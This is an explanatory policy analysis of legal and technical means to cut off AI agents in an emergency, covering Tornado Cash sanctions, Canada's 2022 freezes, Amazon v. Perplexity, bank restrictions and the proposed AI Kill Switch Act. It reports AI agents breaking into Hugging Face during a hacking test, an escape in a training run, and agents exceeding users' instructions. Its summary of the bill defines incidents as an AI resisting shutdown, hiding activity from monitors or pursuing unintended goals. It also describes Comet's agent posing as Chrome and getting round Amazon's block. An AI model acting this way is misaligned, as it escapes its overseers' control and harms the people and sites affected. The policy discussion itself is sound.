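Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides the source of crypto payments. To move 100 ether privately, a user deposits it in a pool and receives a secret code. Later they enter the code to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. Anyone can see the deposits and withdrawals, but if many people have deposited 100 ether, it is hard to tell which deposit belongs to which withdrawal.

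The developers gave up control of the pools in 2020. More than 1,100 people took part in a procedure that made at least 20 of the programs permanently unchangeable, as Judge Willett (2024) explained in *Van Loon v. TREA*, a federal appeals court ruling from the Fifth Circuit. Since then the pools have run automatically for anyone who uses them. One user donated to Ukraine's war effort through Tornado Cash so that Russian hackers could not trace the gift to him. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money.

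The Treasury announced the listing on 8 August 2022 and claimed that criminals had laundered more than 7 billion dollars through Tornado Cash since 2019, including over 455 million stolen by the North Korean hacking group Lazarus. US prosecutors later put the laundered sum at more than 1 billion, according to CVJ.CH's *Tornado Cash*. The Treasury's figure probably includes a good deal of lawful use.

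OFAC first listed Tornado Cash's website, 37 programs and an address for donations. In November it replaced this with a listing that covered 53 Ethereum addresses. According to Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues (2025), in *A Whirlwind of Change*, OFAC described the listed party, Tornado Cash, as an entity made up of its founders, its other developers and its decentralised autonomous organisation, a group of token holders who vote on some features of the project.

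### What stopped and what kept running

Within about a day of the first listing, Circle froze the USDC at the listed addresses, and GitHub suspended the project's code and its developers' accounts. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, and some crypto exchanges began blocking payments to and from the listed addresses.

Circle's freeze stopped the pools that held USDC. Nobody could freeze ether in the same way, so the ether pools kept working. People with lawful money in the pools now needed a licence to withdraw it, and OFAC reminded them that they could apply for one.

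*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured activity in Tornado Cash's ether pools until December 2023. Average weekly transactions fell by 72% after the listing, with deposits falling from about 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from about 1,093 to 341. The number of new addresses making deposits each week fell by about three quarters.

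The money in the pools recovered better than the number of users. After a rush of withdrawals in August 2022, deposits slowly built up again, and three of the four pools held more on average after the listing than before it. The average balance of the fourth, which took deposits of 100 ether and held most of the money, fell by about 4,300 ether, while the other three gained about 2,400 between them. The mixer therefore still worked, but with fewer users it gave each of them less privacy.

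The researchers could not tell where users lived, and US sanctions do not bind most foreigners, so some use would have continued even if every American had obeyed. The fall is still large for a listing that could not change or shut down the programs. The listing seems to have worked mainly by removing the convenient ways to reach them. An AI agent could use the pools without a website by sending instructions directly to the programs.

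### Companies that waited for a court

Every Ethereum payment has to enter a block, a batch of transactions that the network adds to its ledger. Specialised companies called builders choose the transactions for most blocks, and participants called proposers choose which builder's block to add. Twelve builders produced about 79% of the blocks in the study. If all twelve builders had left out Tornado Cash payments, the mixer would have become much harder to use.

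At first, block builders did not shut out Tornado Cash payments. The share of blocks containing them generally rose between September 2022 and December 2023. Builders may not have thought the ban applied to them, because OFAC had given little guidance on what counted as dealing with Tornado Cash and six users were challenging the listing in court.

On 17 August 2023 a federal judge in Texas upheld the listing of Tornado Cash. By the end of that month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had begun excluding Tornado Cash payments. Titan Builder, which had produced 10.6% of blocks since it started in February 2023, handled nearly all the Tornado Cash payments that major builders still processed. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile because it depended on so few companies.

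Most builders cooperated only after a year and a court ruling, and one builder was enough to keep the payments going through. The builders who continued were not doing it for higher fees, since blocks with Tornado Cash payments paid 15% to 23% less in the fees the researchers examined. The researchers attribute the decision to principle. In an emergency involving agents, a government would need to publish precise instructions with its order, because it could not wait for a judge to settle what the order meant.

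### The ruling of November 2024 and the delisting

The users lost before the Texas judge but won on appeal. On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled that OFAC had exceeded its authority by listing the unchangeable programs. IEEPA lets the government block "property", and the court held that property must be something a person can own. It found that nobody can own these programs, because nobody can change them, remove them or stop others from using them.

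The Treasury had argued that its own definition of property includes contracts and services. Willett rejected both arguments. He reasoned that a contract needs at least two parties, and an unchangeable program has nobody on the other side to agree to anything. The Texas judge had compared the programs to a vending machine, but Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. He regarded the programs as tools that people use to perform a service, rather than services themselves. He also noted that the listing did not stop North Korean hackers from retrieving their money from the pools.

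The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash as an organisation could be on the list, and its reasoning does not prevent OFAC from acting against programs that somebody can still change. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warned developers that making their programs upgradeable might bring them within OFAC's reach.

On 21 March 2025 the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) to the Texas court. Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* notes that the Treasury claimed to have "exercised [its] discretion" and did not concede that the ruling had forced it to act. The Treasury then argued that the case was moot, DL News reported. The users still wanted a judgment, so that OFAC could not list Tornado Cash again. On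 28 April the judge found the listing unlawful and barred the government from enforcing it, according to MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025).

OFAC kept one Tornado Cash founder on its sanctions list. In August 2025 a jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transfer business but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. According to CVJ.CH, the court set a retrial for 26 April 2027 on those two charges, which together carry up to 40 years in prison.

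### Canada's freezes of February 2022

In January 2022, truck drivers and others protesting against COVID-19 rules blocked streets around Canada's parliament in Ottawa, and protesters later blocked several border crossings. On 14 February, the federal government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act, and the Emergency Economic Measures Order took effect the next day.

The order told banks, credit unions, insurers, payment processors and crowdfunding sites to stop dealing with any "designated person". OFAC names the people it lists, but the Canadian order defined a designated person as anyone who took part, directly or indirectly, in the protests that the government had banned. Financial institutions had to keep checking whether any customers fitted this definition, freeze the accounts of those who did, and report them to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) or the intelligence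 service. They didn't need a court order, and the government protected them from lawsuits if they acted in good faith.

In practice the banks relied heavily on the police. The RCMP collected names and sent them to the institutions. It said its list covered influential figures in the Ottawa protest and the owners or drivers of vehicles who refused to leave, and that it never supplied a list of donors. It also gave crypto exchanges 253 bitcoin addresses.

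Institutions froze the first accounts within about two days of the order. On 22 February a finance department official told a parliamentary committee that they had frozen just over 200 accounts, which held about 7.8 million Canadian dollars. Later official counts were roughly 280 accounts and 8 million dollars. The police reported giving institutions the details of fewer than 60 people and companies, but one person may hold several accounts, and banks could also identify people on their own.

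Police cleared the Ottawa streets over the weekend of 18 to 20 February. The RCMP then began telling institutions which people were no longer involved, and banks released most of the accounts over the next few days. The government ended the emergency on 23 February. Most people whose accounts the banks froze therefore lost access to them for about a week or less.

The freezes also harmed people who had not protested. When a bank froze a joint account, the protester's spouse lost access too. The order gave people no clear way to show that the bank was wrong or that they had left the protests. Justice Paul Rouleau, who led the public inquiry, criticised this in his February 2023 report, although he concluded that the government had met the legal test for declaring an emergency.

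In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court disagreed with him, ruling that declaring the emergency had been unreasonable. Mosley also found that the financial measures violated the right to be secure against unreasonable search and seizure, because nobody had to meet an objective standard before a bank froze an account. The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal in January 2026.

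| | Tornado Cash | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets | OFAC, which published the addresses | Police, and banks applying a description of conduct |
| First blocks by companies | Within about a day | Within about two days |
| How long the measure lasted | Two years and seven months | About a week |
| First ruling against the government | After 27 months | After 23 months |

### What a list of agents would contain

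OFAC lists persons, which its rules define as individuals and entities, and an AI agent is neither. To cut off an agent in the same way, OFAC would probably have to list whoever operates it and attach the agent's identifiers to that entry, as it does with wallet addresses.

The Fifth Circuit's ruling would be less of an obstacle to sanctioning most agents than it was to sanctioning Tornado Cash. A company that hosts an agent can change it or switch it off, so the agent meets Willett's test of ownership. Someone who runs an open model on a laptop also controls that copy, but sanctioning that person would not block anyone else's copy.

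The bigger problem may be that IEEPA covers only threats that come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. If an American company's agent malfunctioned and damaged other American companies, OFAC would struggle to justify a listing. Powers aimed directly at AI developers would suit that case better.

Some identifiers already exist. Banks have to check who their customers are ("know your customer"), and some payment and identity companies now promote a similar "know your agent" check. It covers who operates the agent, whom it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. Proposed agent IDs would make this easier by giving each agent a separate ID that a website or bank can look up. Visa's registry of approved agents, with a key for each, is an early version for payments.

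| Identifier on the list | Who could check it | How an agent could avoid a match | Who else might lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's name | Banks; AI developers that verify customers | Use an account in another name | People with similar names |
| Wallet address | Exchanges; wallet companies; stablecoin issuers | Move to a new address | Others who share the address |
| Agent's key or registry number | Card networks; websites that check it | Act without identifying itself | Other users of the same agent |
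| AI developer's name | Nearly every company | Switch to another developer's model | All the developer's customers, including people who only chat |

An agent ID could also refer to several things. Suppose a travel company runs 5,000 copies of its booking agent, one for each customer, and one copy starts making fraudulent bookings. If OFAC lists that copy's ID, the company can start another copy with a new ID. If it lists the product's ID, the other 4,999 customers lose their agents too. OFAC could list the company and reach every copy, but American banks would then have to block its payroll as well.

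The best identifier to block depends on the fault. It should be narrow if a single agent has been stolen, and it should be the product's ID if the software is defective. If the defect is in the underlying model, the list would have to cover agents from many companies, and the ID would need to record which model each agent uses. That record would go out of date whenever somebody switched models, as Notion did during the Fable 5 suspension.

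An identifier is also weak if anyone can claim it, as with the account name "OpenAIResearcher" on the German wiki. A digital signature is harder to fake, but if someone steals the signing key, a listing would cut off the victim's agent along with the thief's.

### Who would answer for a wrong match

Suppose a government lists a dangerous agent's registry number, and a hotel platform's software confuses it with the number of the Lisbon traveller's agent. The platform cancels the room and the bank declines the next payment. The traveller may have no good claim against either company, because IEEPA protects people who act in good faith to comply with it. Canada's order gave banks similar protection.

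A company that misses a listed agent, however, could face a penalty even for an honest mistake, so it would be safer refusing too many agents than too few. The traveller would have to ask the bank to check the match again or, if the list is wrong, ask the government to correct it.

Willett worried that sanctions on Tornado Cash might make people liable for crypto they never asked for, since a recipient cannot refuse a transfer. Soon after the listing, somebody sent small sums through the mixer to celebrities' addresses. If a service treated every agent that had dealt with a listed agent as suspect, a listed agent could get others blocked by contacting them.

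A government could reduce these problems by requiring an exact match on a signed identifier and setting up an office that can correct errors within hours. It could also make the operator of an agent registry responsible for wrong entries, since a hotel or bank cannot check them. Several employees may share one agent, much as people shared joint accounts in Canada, so companies would need a rule for what happens to the other employees when the government lists one.

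### The case for a sanctions-style order

A listing solves one of the main practical problems with cutting off agents, which is getting thousands of companies to act at the same time. Once OFAC announces a name, every American bank, exchange and website has a legal duty to stop dealing with it. The companies do not have to negotiate, and they know their competitors face the same duty.

The penalties make companies likely to obey even when they doubt the order. Use of Tornado Cash fell by 72% under a listing that a court later declared unlawful. Companies outside the AI industry, including the hotel platform and the bank, would also have to comply, so the order could work even if the agent's operator refused to help.

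OFAC's licences could exempt useful services without each one having to apply. DigiCert tried to judge about 500 requests for more time and gave up. A government could instead publish a general licence alongside the sanctions listing, perhaps covering agents that hospitals use to order medicine.

If OFAC listed an AI developer, the government would also have to issue a licence at the same moment to allow chat-only use. A listing bans all dealings, so without the licence the developer's American customers could no longer pay for conversations either. The order would then resemble the suspension of Fable 5 more than the proposal to cut off agents alone.

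### The case against it

Sanctions work on parties that the government can identify, and most agents have no identifier that outsiders recognise. OFAC could spend weeks investigating Tornado Cash and collecting its addresses. An hour into an emergency, investigators might not know which company's agents were responsible. OpenAI needed months to trace what its own agents had done.

The order would also miss agents that can operate without any company's cooperation. The ether pools kept working because no intermediary had to approve each use, and an agent on a private machine with its own crypto is in much the same position. Foreign companies outside US jurisdiction could keep serving listed agents unless their own governments issued similar orders.

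Courts could take a long time to correct mistakes. Alegeus obtained a court order against DigiCert in about 20 hours, but Tornado Cash users took more than two years to win a ruling that the listing was unlawful. Mosley's decision came almost two years after the Canadian banks released the accounts. A court can discourage a government from abusing the power again, but a late ruling does little for a company whose agents the government wrongly cut off for a week.

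Canada described conduct instead of naming every target, and a government could do the same for agents with a test that is easier to check than participation in a protest. It could order banks to decline, for 48 hours, every payment made with a token that a card network has issued to an agent. Banks would not have to judge anyone's behaviour, because the card network's label would provide the kind of objective standard that Mosley found missing. The order would miss agents that type in an ordinary card number, and it would block many harmless purchases, but a government could issue it before it knew whose agents were at fault.

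## Amazon v. Perplexity and other refusals of agent traffic

A website or bank can refuse agents without a government order. Several large American companies have done so since 2025. Amazon went furthest by blocking Perplexity's shopping agent and then suing the company when the block failed.

### Amazon's attempts to keep Comet out

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can carry out tasks for the user. If the user asks for a phone charger under 20 dollars, the assistant can find one on Amazon and order it through the user's account. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) reproduces an appeals court's description of how this works. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for moving around Amazon's site. The requests to Amazon come from the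 browser on the user's computer, signed in to the user's account, so they look much like the user's own requests.

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that followed these terms could compare prices but could not place an order from a customer's account.

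Amazon says Perplexity withdrew an earlier purchasing agent when Amazon asked. In August 2025, Comet's agent began signing in to customers' accounts and presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Perplexity refused to stop, Amazon blocked the agent, and Perplexity released a new version that got around the block, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Demands Perplexity Stop AI Tool's Purchasing Ability*.

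On 31 October, Amazon (2025) complained to Perplexity's chief executive that it had asked the company several times to end the undisclosed activity. Perplexity replied publicly that Amazon was more interested in showing people ads, as Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported. Both companies had money at stake, since Amazon sells advertising that an agent may never look at and Perplexity wants people to shop through its browser.

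### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon sued Perplexity in San Francisco on 4 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). It relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and lets some victims sue. It also relied on a similar California law.

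On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a ban meant to last until the court could decide the whole case. She decided that Perplexity's agent, Comet, needed Amazon's permission as well as the customers' to use their accounts. She wrote that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*.

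Chesney delayed the ban for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, put the ban on hold the day it was due to begin, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Amazon had waited four months for the ban, and it did not take effect.

### The appeal

Perplexity argued that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In its opening brief, it warned that Chesney's reading would let internet platforms use criminal law to block competing technology that their own users choose to install (PPC Land, *Perplexity fights back*, 2026).

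On 4 August 2026 three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with Perplexity and lifted the injunction. Their reasoning depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The hacking law applies to "whoever" does so, which the judges took to mean a person or company. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). Perplexity is a company, but its servers never contacted Amazon's directly. That left the user, whose browser had sent the requests, as the one who had accessed Amazon's computers.

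The judges also applied the rule that courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They feared that, under Amazon's reading, ordinary customers could become criminals by using an AI browser. They also did not think Amazon had shown serious harm. Its evidence that the assistant might not choose the best price or product was weak, and its security concerns did not persuade them, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

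The ruling is narrow. In an earlier case, the same court held a company liable after its systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook. The judges distinguished that case because Comet's traffic passes through the user's computer. They did not decide whether they would treat an agent differently if it were more independent or contacted a website from its developer's servers. They noted in a footnote that Amazon can still restrict access through its terms with its own users. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) advises websites to rely on those terms and on technical measures, since the hacking law may not help them.

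Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy, asked what it means for users, since Amazon might sue them instead of Perplexity if they are the ones accessing Amazon. He thought it would be bad if people broke the law by failing to check every website's terms, but he also saw a case for backing a refusal as clear as Amazon's.

The ruling does not oblige Amazon to serve Comet. Amazon can still close accounts or block any request it recognises, but for now it has lost its main legal threat against a developer that works around the block. Agents that run in their developers' data centres are in a weaker position than agents that run in the user's own browser. OpenAI's Dots, for example, works through its own virtual computer, so its requests need not come from the user's machine. A site would have a stronger hacking claim against such an agent's developer and could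 more easily recognise the traffic by its network addresses.

### Where the case stands

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

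Amazon then filed a rewritten complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*).

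On 1 December the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). The August ruling depended on how the assistant reached Amazon, so this decision would make sense if the mobile assistant uses a different route from the desktop one. More than a year after Amazon sued, no court has made a final decision on whether Perplexity broke the law.

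### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon acted much faster against Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026. It asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and Meta declined. On the evening of Sunday 20 September, Amazon began blocking the agent, and people using Muse to shop saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's conditions of use.

Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot see users' passwords or payment methods because they are kept in secure storage that the agent can use without reading.

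If Amazon is right that Muse doesn't identify itself, Amazon can recognise at least some agents that don't identify themselves. Its block of Muse also shows that a large site can turn away a new agent within weeks of launch, with no court order and no help from the developer. But Comet got past Amazon's first block, so early success is weak evidence that a block will last.

### Banks and agents that sign in as their customers

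Banks followed in October, announcing that they would block or limit AI agents acting for customers. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* traces the announcements to the launch of Muse, which made customers more likely to give an agent their banking password.

| Institution | Rule for outside agents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | May not sign in with a customer's credentials | Read-only access to data such as balances |
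| Citi | May not sign in or make transactions on its digital banking platforms | Limited read-only access |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents, including those that try to move money | Read-only connections, in development |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed at the customer's own risk, under terms effective 24 November 2026 | Agent use, which the bank may end at any time |

Bank of America also limits agents' access to deposits while it works out who should be liable for payments that an AI authorises, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person involved whenever money leaves an account.

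Several banks have also changed who pays for mistakes. From 1 January 2027, Chase will treat a customer who gives an agent access as having authorised everything it does. Citi has made customers responsible for the actions of outside agents they let in, and Citizens and PNC made similar changes, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. These terms give customers a reason to be careful, but they do not stop an agent. Wells Fargo has reserved the right to end agent access, which would be more useful in an emergency because the bank could act without first arguing about its contract.

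The evidence that agents have misbehaved inside accounts is thin. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that major banks were blocking agents from operating in customers' accounts and making transactions, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. A separate Axios report said that some agents had gone beyond their users' instructions and that agents had telephoned bank call centres. Axios also reported that Morgan Stanley was blocking agents, but the bank said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* pointed out that the Axios report did not establish that anyone had lost money.

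Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a customer's idle cash from a checking account paying about 0.1% to one paying 3% or more. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold 1.6 trillion dollars in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost about 47 billion dollars a year, according to an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. The Paypers reported that regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions. The restrictions may therefore serve both the banks' interests and their customers' safety.

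Banks treat their own AI tools differently from outside agents. Schwab has launched an assistant called Charley, and Citi's customers take on no extra liability when they use the bank's tools. A bank can also switch off its own agent without having to distinguish it from customers.

Read-only financial connections are close to what the proposal would impose across the economy. With open banking, a customer authorises a provider such as Plaid to fetch account data, usually through OAuth. The connection can let an AI agent see balances without letting it pay anyone, so the customer can still ask about last month's spending. Google and Anthropic have introduced their own read-only financial tools, according to TechRadar.

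A bank has more trouble with an agent that uses the customer's password. The National Law Review notes that the bank's systems can't tell such an agent from the customer. Schwab's chief executive said the firm blocks unauthorised agents 10 to 20 times a week. That is a small number for a company with millions of customers, and it counts only the agents that Schwab recognised.

### How a site recognises an agent

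The simplest way for a site to refuse an agent is to block it by name. Software that requests a web page normally sends a short piece of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the program, and the site can refuse every request with a particular name. The site can also list unwanted programs in a public file called robots.txt, which well-behaved software reads before visiting.

In November 2025 Amazon added ChatGPT-User, the agent ChatGPT uses to fetch live information, to its robots.txt file, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file isn't legally binding and that bots can ignore it. User-agent strings are no more reliable, because a bot can send a false one. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon identify and block its assistant, according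 to Ropes & Gray.

A site can also look for signs of automation in how a visitor behaves. Software may open pages in an unusual order, fill in a form faster than anyone could type, or send requests from a data centre instead of a home. Sites combine many such signs into a score that estimates whether the visitor is automated. This works without the agent's cooperation, but when most visitors are people, even a small error rate can mislabel many of them as software.

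Suppose a hotel platform receives 10 million visits a day from people and 100,000 from agents, and its detection system catches 90% of the agent visits and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. Blocking every flagged visit would stop more visits from people (100,000) than from agents (90,000). On an ordinary day, the platform could show flagged visitors a puzzle instead of blocking them. In an emergency, it might accept wrongly blocking people for an hour, but probably not for a week.

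The third method is cryptographic. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, lets an agent's operator sign the agent's requests. The operator creates a private key and publishes the matching public key on its own website. For each request, the agent signs details such as the address of the site it is contacting and the time the signature expires. The contacted site fetches the public key and checks the signature against it. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol applies the same idea to shopping.

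A valid signature shows which operator sent the request, but not whether the agent is behaving well. A missing signature also reveals very little, because people's browsers don't sign requests this way. If the hotel platform accepted only signed traffic, it would lose nearly all of its human customers.

In an emergency, signatures would let a site refuse one developer's agents within seconds without affecting anyone else. As with agent IDs, this would work less well if the fault were in a model that many companies use.

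### Blocking for many sites at once

Cloudflare, an internet security company, runs a network that sits between the public and millions of websites. Requests to those sites reach Cloudflare first, and Cloudflare can refuse them. One decision by Cloudflare could therefore block requests to many sites, so the sites wouldn't each have to act.

Cloudflare has already used this position against AI companies. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers, programs that collect web pages for AI companies, on new customers' sites unless the owner let them in. The next month it accused Perplexity of crawling sites under an undeclared identity and removed the company from its list of verified bots. Perplexity disputed the accusation.

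The default leaves the final choice with each site's owner. A news publisher may want to keep agents out, while a small hotel may want the bookings they bring. In an emergency, Cloudflare could presumably apply one rule to every site, as security companies do when a serious software flaw appears, but owners who depend on agents might object, or switch the rule off if they could.

Cloudflare's system for scoring bots depended on a file that the company rebuilt every five minutes and sent across its whole network. On 18 November 2025 a faulty version of the file grew too large for the software that read it, and much of the network failed for about three hours, leaving people unable to reach ChatGPT and other services. An intermediary can therefore change how it treats bots almost everywhere within minutes, but a mistake in the change can end the conversations that the proposal is meant to spare.

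Cloudflare also cannot see much more than the site could. It compares traffic across many sites, which helps it notice an agent that visits thousands of them, but an agent that makes one purchase from its user's own browser gives it much less evidence. Sites that use another intermediary, or none, would have to act for themselves.

### Meta's ban on chatbots in WhatsApp

A company that refuses other companies' AI may also face the competition authorities. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms on which businesses use WhatsApp, its messaging service, to exclude general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT starting 15 January 2026. A shop could still use AI to answer its customers. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app.

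Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the terms while it investigated whether Meta was abusing its strong position in messaging. The European Commission opened its own investigation that month, and in February 2026 it told Meta it intended to order temporary measures. Meta partly gave way in March, before either investigation had reached a final decision, by offering to let rival chatbots onto WhatsApp in Europe for 12 months for a fee.

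Unlike the WhatsApp ban, which cut people off from conversations, the proposal would cut off actions. But a company that shut out rival agents and kept its own would invite the same complaint, and Schwab and Citi, for instance, both have their own AI tools. A two-day emergency refusal that also covered the company's own agents would be much easier to defend than a permanent rule that favoured them. A competition authority would also have little time to act, since the Italian order came about two months after Meta announced its terms.

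### Using refusals in an emergency

The main advantage of refusal by websites and banks is that it doesn't require the AI developer's agreement. Amazon blocked Muse after Meta had said no. If a site could recognise the agent, it could also block one that no developer could switch off because it runs an open model on a private machine.

Each refusal protects only the company that makes it. If Amazon blocks a faulty shopping agent, the agent can try another shop a minute later. Delta and Yelp have also blocked agents, according to The National Law Review, but many businesses want sales from agents and will be slow to block them. An industry body or an intermediary such as Cloudflare could pass on a warning, but each company would still have to decide whether to believe it and how many customers it was willing to lose.

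Companies could avoid some of the difficulty of recognising agents by requiring a person to approve certain actions. In an emergency, the hotel platform could require every customer to approve each payment with a fingerprint on their phone. An agent signed in as the traveller could still search for rooms but could not book one without the traveller. The check would apply to agents that hide as well as those that sign their requests. It would also slow down every human customer, and it would not stop an agent whose owner approved every request without checking it.

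Refusals also affect whether agents identify themselves. Amazon asks agents in its terms to give their names but forbids them to use customers' accounts, so a developer whose agent shops for people loses its business by complying. Sites that want to block agents by signature in an emergency would have to admit signed agents the rest of the time, at least for some purposes. Schwab's planned connections would do this by giving agents an approved way to read an account, which the firm could close without affecting customers' own logins.

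## The AI Kill Switch Act and other legal powers to order a cut-off

Websites and banks that refuse agents do so individually, for their own reasons. A government could order many companies to act together, but only where the law allows it. Sanctions and emergency account freezes apply to people and their money, but in 2026 members of Congress proposed a power over AI systems themselves.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

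U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. The copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

The bill would apply to a company that meets three conditions. It must run an AI system, or a product built on one, whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. It must offer the technology to others, for example through an API. It must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. OpenAI would almost certainly qualify, and so would a cloud provider with large enough sales of other developers' models, but a start-up with an expensive model and few customers would not. The bill exempts anyone who offers a model only for personal,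 academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through CISA, would update these definitions every year.

Each covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, and shut it down altogether. It would also have to be able to suspend access for a single account, user or "use pattern" that the company or DHS had identified as a risk.

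### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these abilities after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to respond in proportion to the incident, preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm to DHS that it had complied. DHS would then check compliance by audit or inspection.

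Suppose DHS issued an order at noon on a Monday. The company could ask DHS to reconsider until noon on Wednesday, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If it asked at the last moment, DHS would have until the following Monday to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline in minutes or hours for carrying out the stop.

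After offering a company a hearing, DHS could fine it up to $20 million for each day it violated the emergency provisions and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so the fine alone might not persuade it to withdraw a popular product. DHS could also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could sue, and defying a judge would be a much bigger step for the company than defying DHS.

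### What counts as an incident

DHS could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Unintended conduct that killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million of economic damage would count. So would an AI system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding what it was doing from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, even if no one was hurt. This definition is broader than the summary in Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, which describes a covered incident as a deployed model causing catastrophic harm.

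The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its faults. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that DHS had no power to act. DHS could reply that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. The September incident happened in a training run, which the exemption may not cover. This wording needs to be clearer because the best-documented escapes have happened inside developers' own research systems.

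An order would also apply only to "the covered entity at issue", so if agents built on one company's model were causing damage, DHS could not order other developers to stop theirs as a precaution. It would need a separate incident for each developer.

### Whether an order would stop tools and payments

Rep. Ted Lieu's office explained the bill by citing AI that takes actions, with "executing financial transactions" as its first example. Yet the bill imposes no duties on banks, card networks, stablecoin issuers, identity providers or websites as such. An order to the developer would not stop a payment an agent had already submitted or a nightly job with its own key.

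DHS could arguably order the company to refuse requests that arrive with a list of the developer's tools and keep answering the rest, because such requests are a recognisable pattern of use. When DHS writes the rules, it must also consider requiring a graduated set of responses, including "disabling or restricting a capability". A company could then turn off web browsing or code execution and leave the model running. But after considering this, DHS could decide to require only the less targeted abilities.

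Another graduated response is to move whatever depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. This would help a hospital that relies on the model to sort its messages, but it would also keep agents running, as happened when Notion moved its customers' agents to an older Claude model.

*ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, interprets the shutdown duty as covering a company's AI agents. The bill's text supports this interpretation, because it defines an AI system to include software and tools that operate autonomously by using AI. The definition probably covers a harness that OpenAI hosts. A travel agency that runs its own harness would be outside the bill unless it met the revenue test, but its agent would still stop if it depended on a model whose developer had received a shutdown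 order.

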